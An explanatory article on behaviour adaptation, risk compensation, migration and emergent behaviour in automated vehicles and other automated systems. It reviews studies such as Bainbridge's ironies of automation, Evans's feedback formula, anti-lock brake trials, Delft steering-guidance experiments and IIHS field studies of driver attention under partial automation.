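# Behaviour Adaptation, Risk Migration and Trust in Emergent Behaviour in Highly Automated Systems

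## What behaviour adaptation, migration and emergent behaviour mean

Behaviour adaptation, migration and emergent behaviour are ways in which an automated system in daily use comes to differ from the one its designers had in mind. Behaviour adaptation, a term from road safety research, means that people change their habits around a new machine. Migration, from industrial safety, means that everyday practice gradually moves toward limits the designers wanted it to avoid. Emergent behaviour, from complexity science, means that people and machine together do things that neither would do alone.

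*Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) describes a small example from a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people drove along a narrow, curved lane between cones, with and without a motor that nudged the steering wheel toward the right path. They averaged 105.7 km/h unaided and 113.3 km/h with continuous guidance. The guidance is not connected to the accelerator, so an engineer who studied the car alone, or who held its speed constant, would see better lane keeping but not the extra speed.

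### What the automation does and what it leaves to people

Most of the evidence comes from road vehicles, which researchers classify using a scale from the standards body SAE International. The scale is based on who drives and who has to step in when something goes wrong.

| Level | Name | What the automation does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
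| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Keeps watching and stays responsible |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Drives, within set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High automation | Drives within set conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Nothing, while the automation is on |
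| 5 | Full automation | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the automation is designed to work. A level describes a feature while it is running, not the whole car. *From Human Computer Interaction to Human Systems Migration* (Weiser, Preutenborbeck et al., 2025) points out that one vehicle can offer several levels and that some of its automation may be off at any moment. Designers therefore also have to define the transitions, above all the takeover request, by which the automation hands back control in a situation it cannot handle.

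The question of what happens to the person who receives that request is older than automated cars. The best-known answer comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. It argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, but leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

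Operators need skill to take over, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual. They also lack knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process, which is impossible for an operator who has to act within seconds.

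Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The operator also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant's owners installed it because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. More training is the obvious remedy, and because operators get the least practice with the automation that fails least, the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

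Bainbridge's argument drew on scattered studies rather than one decisive experiment, and it concerned professionals. It probably applies more strongly to private motorists, who get no simulator sessions between failures of their automation. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the same criticism to human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and work to people. Its standard remedies are training, procedures, design and more automation, and any of these can worsen the problem it is meant to solve.

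### Behaviour adaptation and trust

Behaviour adaptation is a change in people's behaviour that follows the introduction or alteration of a system and that the system's designers did not intend. This definition follows the 1990 OECD report *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System*. For example, Melman, de Winter and Abbink cite a 1996 study by Sagberg and colleagues in which taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely than taxis without them. The drivers seem to have responded to the shorter braking distance by leaving a smaller gap. A driver who brakes because a collision warning has sounded is not adapting in this sense, because the designers intended that response.

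A commuter who buys a car with good driver assistance and gives up the train is a harder case, because they drive more but not more riskily. *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance* lists this kind of extra mobility as an example of adaptation, along with novices taking to the road and people driving in slippery conditions. A later revision of the OECD definition covers such cases by including travellers and travel behaviour. This seems right if the aim is to count harm, since driving more kilometres offsets some of the benefit of making each one safer. Adaptation can also be good, as when closer following lets a motorway carry more traffic.

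How much people adapt depends partly on how far they trust the system. Trust is the user's willingness to rely on the automation, while trustworthiness is how reliably the automation does its job in the situation at hand. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's trustworthiness. Mismatches arise easily. Weiser and colleagues imagine a driver who changes from a car with radar-based cruise control to one that relies on cameras, both of them level 2. In heavy rain the cameras may miss an obstacle that the radar would have detected, and the driver, whose trust is based on experience with the radar, is not ready to step in.

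Too much trust leads to misuse, such as falling asleep while using partial automation, and too little leads to disuse. Behaviour alone does not always show the attitude behind it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators ran the process manually on night shifts when no managers were there. They may have doubted the automation or wanted to keep up their manual skills.

### Migration of practice, of people and of risk

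The word "migration" has at least three uses in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) uses it for the gradual movement of everyday practice toward the limits of safe operation, under pressure to reduce cost and effort. *Risk migration* (2021), an information paper from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, describes an example. A crew sealing off old wells met far more gas than the planners had thought credible. Stopping to reassess would have taken time and money, so the crew closed the engine-room air intakes, throttled the flow and vented the gas near those intakes. The gas did not ignite, and the crew did the same on other wells. The paper offers as a possible explanation that the workaround had become the normal way of working.

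Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by working to rule, and that even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modify their procedures. Not all of these departures are migration, because the definition requires movement toward a limit. A shortcut that has stayed the same for ten years, with its safety margin intact, is a borderline case at most. The people doing the work may be unable to tell such a shortcut from migration, because where a plant has several layers of protection, the loss of one has no visible effect.

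Human systems migration is a newer idea, and it involves no drift toward a limit. Flemisch, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Systems Integration to Human Systems Migration*, use the term for the process in which people, technology, organisations and their environment move together from one configuration to another, for instance from manual driving up the levels of automation and back down. They expect this to take at least two decades on the roads, with vehicles of different levels mixing in traffic all the while. Their German research project, MiRoVA (Migration of Road Vehicle Automation), sorts the moves by direction:

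- Upward migration takes a driver to a higher level. The danger is over-confidence, and Weiser and colleagues place the worst of it between level 2 and levels 3 and 4, where a driver can mistake a system that needs supervision for one that does not.
- Sideways migration keeps the level and changes the implementation, as in the move from radar to cameras.
- Downward migration takes a driver to a less automated car. Someone used to a braking assistant may wait for it to act in a car that has none.

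Weiser and colleagues can cite real crashes in which over-confidence was a main cause as evidence for the upward risk. So far, the evidence for the sideways and downward risks comes only from imagined situations, and the project has only recently begun. A driver can go through a human systems migration in one afternoon by collecting a hire car. This involves no cost pressure or gradual erosion, so findings about one kind of migration do not carry over to the other.

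Risk migration means that a reduced risk reappears in another place, group of people, time or type of failure. (NOPSEMA's paper of that title uses the term instead for Rasmussen's drift of practice.) Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call the version that shifts harm between groups "risk transfer". They quote a hypothetical automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall but leaves pedestrians worse off.

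Risk migration is harder to establish on real roads. If crashes fall at a dangerous junction after engineers treat it but rise nearby, the treatment may have pushed traffic, and the risk with it, onto other streets. But authorities tend to pick sites for treatment after a bad run, so the sites they passed over had a comparatively good one, and crash counts there will tend to climb back toward their average regardless of the treatment. Styles, Houghton and colleagues (2010), in *Road safety engineering risk assessment. Part 2*, found the existing research flawed and inconclusive, and could not tell whether crash risk migration was real or a statistical artefact of this kind. In *An investigation into potential migration of run-off-road crashes after treatments of sites*, researchers in Western Australia similarly asked whether a successful road programme had prevented crashes or only delayed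 them until the next untreated stretch.

### Emergent behaviour, weak and strong

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that results from interactions among its parts and that no part has by itself. *Emergent Behaviour* (Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa, 2016) describes an airport design in which aircraft would frequently taxi across a runway that others used for take-off, and an alert would warn the air traffic controller when two aircraft began to use the runway at once. Analysts first used fault trees and event trees, diagrams that trace how single failures combine, and estimated that the alert would greatly reduce risk. A later Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs through the operation many times with randomly varying delays and reactions, showed only a small benefit. In most cases where the controller could pass on a warning in time, one of the pilots had already seen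 the conflict and started to resolve it. When the pilots had missed it, the alert often came too late.

The risk of collision on procedural ocean routes is emergent because it belongs to the traffic as a whole, not to any single aircraft. But analysts can calculate it on paper from the layout of the parallel routes, the traffic flow and the statistics of large deviations from course. The philosopher Mark Bedau, whose scheme Blom and colleagues adopt, calls such properties "resultant". They pose little of the difficulty that worries safety engineers.

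Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but can be derived only by simulation, that is, by running the system and observing what happens. The runway alert fits this definition, although one could object that Bedau had deterministic simulations in mind. Strongly emergent properties cannot be derived from the parts even in principle, and they themselves influence those parts. Bedau's example is consciousness.

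Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, likewise calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when it cannot be deduced even in principle, but weakly emergent when it is *unexpected* given the principles that govern the parts. Bedau deliberately left surprise out because it depends on the observer. In the Delft experiment, for example, the researchers predicted the speeding before they measured it, so it can hardly have surprised them, but it might well surprise a designer who had only tested the guidance at constant speed.

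When engineers say "emergence", they nearly always mean weak emergence. A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describes emergence as "something we count on and something we fear". Interactions between an aeroplane's components let it fly although no component can fly by itself, but the same kind of interaction sometimes produces behaviour that nobody wanted. Another set of INCOSE slides raises the question of whether strong emergence exists.

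Sources define these terms differently, though. The systems engineering handbook SEBoK, in its article *Emergence*, reports a division into simple, weak and strong types in which "strong" means unexpected. This includes behaviour that first appears in a simulation, which Bedau's definition classes as weak. When an engineer reports strong emergence, it is therefore worth asking whether the behaviour was impossible to derive or only unexpected.

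Blom and colleagues suggest the safety culture of an airline or a control centre as an example of strong emergence, because simulation has not revealed its causal relationships. This does not seem enough, since a failed simulation shows only that nobody has derived the property yet, and strong emergence requires that nobody could. The distinction matters considerably in practice because a designer can search for weakly emergent behaviour before release but could do little about the strong kind. However, Bedau allows for weak emergence where the necessary simulation would be unfeasible or infinite, so designers may not find a behaviour in time even if it is derivable in principle.

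### Adaptation as a source of emergent behaviour

Adaptation is something people do, whereas emergent behaviour arises from the whole system, and either can occur without the other. On a busy road, for example, a slight rise in traffic can make the flow collapse suddenly even if no driver has changed any habit. Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020) argue in *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* that the two are nevertheless closely linked, because adaptation is an important source of emergence.

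Their reasoning starts from how engineers build the automation. Its algorithms often imitate data from people driving without it, and they choose actions by maximising a reward function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. Once the automation is in the car, the driver no longer drives like the people in the data. Some drivers switch it off and others rely on it too much. Which of these happens depends on the combination of the driver's attitude, the algorithm, the design of the controls and the road. The behaviour is emergent because researchers cannot predict it by studying the driver or the vehicle alone.

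Behaviour adaptation is more worrying when the automation also adapts to the driver. A driver who feels well supported takes more risks. The system responds with more support, which encourages further risk-taking, and the automation gradually replaces the driver. A reward function that scores only the joint result cannot detect this because it does not separate the human's contribution from the machine's. The car may continue to perform well until it leaves its operational design domain, when it depends on a driver who has largely stopped driving.

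Blom and colleagues cite a similar account from work on complex systems, by Zarboutis and Wright, in which each component adapts to its neighbours using local information, usually unaware of the resulting pattern, and the pattern in turn affects the components. But Melman, Beckers and Abbink describe their loop as a scenario in a short position paper and report no measurement of it. The guidance in the speeding experiment followed fixed rules and did not learn, so the experiment supports only the part of the loop in which the driver adapts.

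They therefore propose that engineers build the algorithm with models of how people drive and how drivers change in response to it. The Delft group has used such knowledge to weaken steering guidance at high speed, which removes the reward for speeding. Because every model simplifies, they also want the driver and the automation to share the steering wheel as long as the driver remains responsible. A driver who disagrees with the automation then feels the disagreement as a force in the hands and can correct it immediately.

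## How users spend added safety on speed, time or comfort

When drivers notice that a device has made driving safer or easier, they often drive faster, leave smaller gaps or pay less attention. Researchers call this kind of behaviour adaptation risk compensation. As a result, crashes fall by less than the engineers expected.

Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans, describes an experiment that isolates how drivers trade added safety for time. Drivers waited in a car at a crossroads closed to the public while another car approached at constant speed. They judged the last moment at which they would still cross in front of it. The experimenters could switch the waiting car between normal and restricted acceleration. Normal acceleration added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but drivers who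 had it accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of the added margin.

When drivers do not adapt to a safety device, it is often because they do not notice it. Evans knew of no measurable response to safety changes that road users cannot see, such as reinforcing beams inside car doors. In the Delft study of steering guidance, Melman and colleagues cite evidence that drivers adapt more to night-vision displays than to electronic stability control, which they cannot see working.

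Seat belts are harder to explain, because everyone who wears one notices it, yet drivers barely seem to respond. Evans argues that this is because a belt changes how bad a crash will be but not how likely it is, and likelihood influences behaviour much more. Evans concedes that people would surely drive carefully in a car loaded with dynamite, but only because death would then be a real prospect.

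### Evans's feedback formula

Evans compares such responses with a simple formula:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected change

The expected change is what engineers predict if everyone behaves as before, and f measures how users respond. If engineers expect a new device to cut crashes by 20% and f is −0.4, the actual reduction is (1 − 0.4) × 20%, or 12%. Users have traded the other 8 percentage points for speed, time or comfort.

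| Value of f | What happens | An expected 20% reduction becomes | An example from Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Users add to the benefit | More than 20% | Possibly the US speed limit of 1974, after which casualties also fell on roads it did not affect |
| 0 | Users do not respond | 20% | Seat-belt laws, approximately |
| Between 0 and −1 | Users spend part of the benefit | 12% if f = −0.4 | Studded winter tyres |
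| −1 | Users spend all of it | 0% | New traffic signals, which changed the types of crash but not the total |
| Below −1 | The measure backfires | A 4% increase if f = −1.2 | Painted pedestrian crossings |

Swedish researchers measured speeds on a bend and found that cars with studded tyres went faster than cars without them but still had more grip in reserve. Painted pedestrian crossings, by contrast, were about twice as risky for each pedestrian as unpainted ones. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones, partly because more people used the painted crossings. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful.

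The formula also covers changes that ought to make travel more dangerous. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, the authorities expected a temporary rise in deaths, but deaths fell substantially. Here f is again below −1, but the effect is beneficial.

Evans presents f as a way to classify results, not to explain them. f also includes any error in the engineers' forecast. If a device works less well on real roads than on the test track, f will be negative even if no driver has changed any habit. To establish risk compensation, researchers therefore need to observe a change in behaviour as well as a disappointing crash record.

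### What drivers might be holding constant

Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory is the best-known and most disputed explanation of risk compensation. According to the theory, drivers have a target level of risk per hour and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. Ray Fuller proposed in 2005 that drivers instead keep the difficulty of the task steady, mainly by changing speed. Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala argued in 1974 that drivers normally feel no risk at all. They proposed that a driver's speed depends on other motives, such as being in a hurry, until some threshold is crossed and the driver feels threatened and drives more cautiously.

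These accounts make different predictions when a device changes risk and difficulty by different amounts. If a lane-keeping system takes most of the effort out of steering but prevents hardly any crashes, Fuller's account predicts that drivers will speed up, while Wilde's predicts no change unless drivers mistake the comfort for safety. If new brakes stop the car sooner but feel the same in ordinary use, Wilde's account predicts that drivers who know about them will offset the whole safety benefit, while Fuller's predicts that they will change little. Näätänen and Summala's account predicts a response mainly where fear of not stopping had been holding drivers back, for instance on ice.

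*What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018) repeated three influential experiments in one simulator study. Two of the original experiments had supported Wilde and Fuller. The third had supported Gibson and Crooks's older idea that drivers preserve a margin of safety around the car, so the study did not directly test Näätänen and Summala's threshold.

A quantity that drivers regulate should stay constant when they choose their own speed and change when someone else fixes the speed. Taylor's experiment in the 1960s showed only the first of these. Taylor measured the skin response, an electrical sign of tension, of 12 people driving near London and found it about the same on fast country roads as in slow shopping streets. As Taylor admitted, the response would also stay constant if it had nothing to do with risk.

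Twenty-four people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along lanes of four widths, once at a fixed 90 km/h, once at a fixed 130 km/h and once at whatever speed they liked. The researchers recorded skin response, asked the drivers to rate their effort every 20 seconds, and calculated how soon the car would leave the lane if the driver held the wheel still. They then scored each measure from −1 to 1, where 1 means the measure behaves exactly as it should if drivers are regulating it.

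| Measure, at freely chosen speed | Narrowest lane (2.0 m) | Widest lane (3.6 m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 91.7 km/h | 148.4 km/h | – |
| Skin response (microsiemens) | 7.4 | 7.7 | 0.01 |
| Effort (0 to 10) | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0.06 |
| Time before leaving the lane | 1.2 s | 3.0 s | 0.17 |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

People drove much faster in wider lanes, but none of the three theories explains this well. Skin response hardly varied even when the researchers forced people to drive at 130 km/h with 10 centimetres to spare on each side, so its constancy when drivers chose their own speed means little. Effort and safety margin did respond to the fixed speeds, but they were not constant when drivers chose their own. To keep the same margin in the widest lanes as in the narrowest, drivers would have needed to go 350 to 800 km/h, and the simulated car could reach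 only 210 km/h.

Fuller's idea retains some support. In the widest lane, people rated the effort at 2.3 at their own speed and 1.4 at a fixed 130 km/h, while in the narrowest lane they rated it at 7.0 and 7.8, so choosing their own speed evened out the effort a little. How often drivers reversed the direction of the steering wheel scored best of all the measures, although none of the three theories had proposed it. Drivers may regulate how busy their hands are. Melman and colleagues treat this as an idea for further study, since their participants were few and mostly students. The flat skin response is weak support for Näätänen and Summala, because nobody can get hurt in a simulator and real roads may well produce a different result.

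### Anti-lock brakes in Munich and the United States

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they shorten the stopping distance on most surfaces. In the early 1980s they were still rare and had done well in tests, which made them a good subject for a trial of Wilde's theory. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes how researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

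German insurers had found higher crash rates among cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers chose to buy them. The taxi trial avoided this problem by random assignment, so drivers did not choose their brakes. A German forecast had put the reduction in severe crashes at 10 to 15% if every car had anti-lock brakes. According to Evans, the taxis with the brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net change. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and trusting the brakes too much in certain conditions.

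The value of f in the Munich trial was close to −1 when calculated from the number of crashes, as Wilde's theory requires. But the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concludes that the brakes did reduce harm, though by less than expected. The trial therefore gives a different value of f for injuries than for crashes.

American crash statistics show a similar exchange of one type of crash for another. An early analysis by Charles Kahane found that anti-lock brakes (ABS) reduced fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads by 24%, while fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28%. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, later repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. Its *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009) puts the net effect on fatal crashes close to zero, with fatal run-off-road crashes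 of cars up by 9%. On wet, snowy or icy roads the increase was 34%, according to Trailer/Body Builders' *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says*. ABS did clearly reduce less serious crashes, and Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009) gives reductions in nonfatal crash involvements of 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks.

This looks like risk migration from one type of crash to another. Risk compensation is an obvious possible cause, since a driver who trusts the brakes may enter a wet bend too fast. NHTSA looked for this change in behaviour and did not find it. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent instrumented cars to 12 long-distance commuters for two months, telling them that the study was a test of recording equipment. For one month, they removed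 the fuse that powered the anti-lock system and hid every sign of it. Speed, following distance, acceleration and overtaking did not differ significantly with and without anti-lock brakes.

Twelve drivers are too few to rule out a small effect, although the measurements were sensitive enough to detect differences between younger and older drivers. In a companion study, researchers measured speeds at the roadside in Ohio and used number plates to identify which cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant.

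An earlier closed-course experiment by Smiley and Rochford found the opposite. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, but they had first heard an explanation of the benefits and practised emergency stops. Ordinary drivers know much less. In a national telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues cite, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. Taxi drivers are on the road all day in every kind of weather, so they probably learn what their brakes can do. This may be why the Munich taxi drivers compensated and the commuters did not.

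NHTSA also tested other explanations for the run-off-road crashes. One was that anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning, so a driver who steers sharply in a panic might leave the road instead of sliding straight ahead. Drivers in the simulator and on the test track did steer excessively, but few left the road. The brakes performed well except on loose gravel, where they lengthened stopping distances by an average of 27%. By 2002 the agency had found no cause that clearly accounted for the missing benefit. The American figures are therefore weak evidence for risk compensation, though writers on the subject often cite anti-lock brakes as the standard example.

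### Steering guidance and adaptive cruise control

The Delft experiment on steering guidance gives more direct evidence because the researchers observed the behaviour. Participants chose to drive faster with continuous guidance, which cut their time over the 13.1 km measured stretch from 440 seconds to 411. They also took some of the benefit as comfort, as their workload ratings fell from 48 to 33 out of 100. They kept some of it as safety, because despite the higher speed, the share of time they spent outside the cones fell from 7.2% to 3.4% and they had more time to correct their steering before leaving the lane.

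Melman and colleagues object to faster driving even when it leaves a larger margin, because the margin exists only while the guidance works. If a sensor fails or an obstacle appears, a faster driver has less time to react and hits harder. Their route ended in a sharp bend that a car could not take at more than about 125 km/h. The two drivers who strayed furthest from the lane centre there, by 1.4 and 0.6 metres, both had continuous guidance and had entered the bend at 135 and 117 km/h. These are only two drivers, and average lane keeping in the bend did not differ significantly between the conditions.

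An earlier simulator study by Mars and colleagues found no increase in speed with steering guidance. It compared two separate groups of 12, so differences between the drivers could have hidden an effect. Its road was also wider than the Delft study's, and no red dot appeared on the screen when a driver strayed. The Delft drivers could constantly see how much the guidance was helping them, which may have encouraged them to speed up.

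Adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed set by the driver and slows down behind other traffic, also seems to encourage speeding. Melman and colleagues cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Dragutinovic and colleagues as evidence that drivers go faster with it. This finding is harder to interpret than the one about steering, because the system returns to the set speed whenever the road clears, while an unaided driver might let the speed drop. Only choosing a higher setting counts as adaptation. On real roads, drivers probably also switch the system on when traffic is flowing freely and they would be driving fast anyway. A fair comparison has to match the traffic conditions and should check whether drivers have used the benefit to look away from the road, as they may under partial automation.

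### Withdrawing the help at high speed

The Delft researchers also tested a way to stop the speeding. They kept the guidance at full strength below 125 km/h and reduced it linearly to zero between 125 and 130 km/h, so drivers got no guidance above that speed. In their later paper on emergent behaviour, Melman and colleagues describe this as reducing assistance above the speed limit, but the simulated road had no legal limit. The researchers had chosen the threshold from pilot tests.

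With this version people averaged 106.4 km/h, close to their unaided speed of 105.7 km/h, and they still had better lane keeping and a lower workload. Fourteen of the 24 never went above 125 km/h during the measured drive, so they never felt the guidance weaken. Knowing that it would weaken was apparently enough to limit their speed. They had all driven above 130 km/h in a practice run because the experimenter asked them to feel the support disappear. Drivers who buy such a car and never read the manual may respond differently.

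A second design applied force only when the car was about to stray more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, so it was inactive 84% of the time. Speed again stayed close to the unaided level, at 108.3 km/h, but drivers did not report a significantly lower workload than without guidance. The fading version therefore seems better, though it gives drivers no help at the speeds where a mistake does most harm. Melman and colleagues raise this ethical and legal problem, and add that lane-keeping systems already on sale also stop working in some conditions, including sharp bends. Participants used each design for only about 13 minutes, which is too short to show whether the remedy lasts.

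### Whether people always restore the old risk

The strong form of risk homeostasis implies that f is −1 for every device that leaves people's appetite for risk unchanged. Evans rejects this and compares the theory to belief in a flat earth. After seat-belt laws took effect, deaths fell by about as much as the belts' effectiveness in crashes would predict, which puts f between −0.1 and 0.2. When some American states repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, deaths rose by roughly the expected amount, and riders did not offset the lost protection by taking more care.

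Long-run figures support the same conclusion. The US road death rate per mile was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, but speeds could not plausibly have risen enough to keep the hourly risk constant.

A defender of the theory could reply that the target level of risk fell over those decades, or that drivers keep their *feeling* of risk constant while the actual danger changes. The first reply can explain any result unless the target is measured independently of the crash rate. Evans accepts that the second is possible, and that a driver wearing a belt on a modern motorway may feel about as safe as someone on a country road in 1920. But if the theory claims only that the feeling stays constant, it no longer predicts that safety devices will fail.

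Economists offer a reason to expect partial offsets. In their models, a driver weighs the time saved by going faster against the added danger. A safety device makes each extra kilometre per hour less dangerous, so the driver drives somewhat faster but keeps some of the added safety. Evans doubts that people make such calculations, and mentions an August survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no destination and were driving around to enjoy the air conditioning. Still, the models fit the results for studded tyres and for the drivers waiting at the crossroads, because drivers in both cases kept part of what they gained.

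Partial offsets are common enough for designers to plan for them, particularly when a device makes the car noticeably easier to drive or more capable. Rasmussen expected people in industry to compensate for wider safety margins too. The size of the offset is much harder to predict. Evans holds that researchers can establish f only by measuring it after a device is in use, and usually with great difficulty.

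## How attention, reliance and skill change with use

Drivers in the Delft simulator sped up within minutes of getting steering guidance. Other changes build up as people gain experience with automation, and they involve three processes that run at different speeds:

- Attention to the task can fall within days or weeks.
- Reliance, meaning how much of the task people leave to the automation, follows the reliability they have experienced.
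- Manual skill fades through lack of practice, probably over months or longer.

Reduced attention, misplaced reliance and lost skill can each make a person respond late or wrongly when the automation fails, so investigators may struggle to tell which one contributed to an accident. The remedies differ, though. An alarm may help a driver who has stopped looking at the road, but it does little for one who does not know that the car's cameras work badly in heavy rain, or one who has forgotten how to control a car on ice.

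### Why rare failures teach people to stop checking

Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, cite a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See as evidence that people's reliance on automation tends to follow their trust in it. In one study of a route-planning aid, the difference between people's trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability strongly predicted whether they relied on it. This suggests that a person whose skill has faded may rely more on automation even if the automation has not improved.

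Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse in 1997. Calibrated trust would prevent both, but trust changes slowly. It stays low for some time after a run of failures, even if the automation is working well again. It is also affected by things unrelated to reliability, such as a display's colours and layout.

Calibration is especially hard when failures are rare. Suppose a car's automation makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours on average, and a commuter uses it for 250 hours a year. If the mistakes come at random, about 78% of such commuters will see none in their first year. Their checks will have found nothing, just as they would with a system that never fails. If the system failed ten times as often, about 92% would see at least one mistake that year. Making automation more reliable can therefore make people worse at supervising it, long before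 it no longer needs supervision. People who check less also notice fewer of the small errors that might have corrected their impression.

Lee and Seppelt describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after it lost its GPS signal and its navigation system began to estimate the position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on its planned course while the error grew. They did not act on indications from nearby boats, lights on the shore or changes in the colour of the water. The chart gave no sign that the quality of its data had changed, so the display contributed to the accident, as did the crew's trust in it. Professional supervision prevented neither this accident nor the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle in 2018.

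Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla owners for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), most of whom had access to both systems. Autopilot was an established system for motorways, while FSD Beta was an unfinished, less reliable one that also drove on city streets. Both were partial automation, so drivers had to supervise them constantly. With Autopilot, 73 people described a lower workload and 22 described relying on it too much. Some let their minds wander or slept, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to defeat the sensor that checks for hands. With FSD Beta, 25 people described a higher workload and 19 described more stress, because they had to be ready for a mistake at any moment.

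This is consistent with drivers relying more on systems they have found reliable, but reliability was not the only difference. City streets demand more attention than motorways, and Tesla had warned FSD Beta users that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The interviewees were also enthusiasts recruited through online communities, so the counts do not show how common each behaviour is among Tesla drivers.

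### The first month with partial automation

In-car cameras give better evidence than interviews. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on two field studies, each a month long, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) covers 29 volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires the driver to keep hold of the steering wheel. The researchers divided the volunteers into groups of ten, ten and nine because Volvo updated the software during the three years of data collection. They looked for drivers with their hands off the wheel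 and for distractions that occupy both eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. They compared these behaviours between the first two weeks and the last two, and between driving with and without Pilot Assist.

All three groups were more prone to these distractions with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two groups, distraction with Pilot Assist also became more likely in the second half of the month. The third group hardly changed, because its members were already distracted for more than 30% of the time in the first half. These drivers had the latest software, but the researchers had also started recruiting only people who drove a lot on motorways, where Pilot Assist works best. Reagan and colleagues suggest that driving so much in favourable conditions may have sped up the adaptation. With nine people and two changes at once, they could not separate the effects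 of software and recruitment.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that ten S90 drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The researchers calculated these figures after correcting errors in how they had coded the video. Ratios from ten people are imprecise, and the 17-fold increase may partly reflect how rarely the drivers took both hands off the wheel at the start.

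### What drivers learn from attention reminders

Manufacturers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. The second IIHS and MIT study examined how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to the monitor in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, the car showed a message and a flashing blue light. The driver could clear this reminder by nudging the wheel or using certain other controls. Otherwise the car issued increasingly insistent warnings, then slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

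The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 72 escalated beyond the first reminder. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became more frequent per mile, while escalated warnings became much rarer.

| What drivers might learn | First reminders | Escalated warnings |
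|---|---|---|
| To keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road | Fall | Fall |
| To ignore the monitor | Rise | Rise |
| To satisfy the monitor just in time | Rise | Fall |
| Observed change from week 1 to week 4 | Up 26% | Down 64% |

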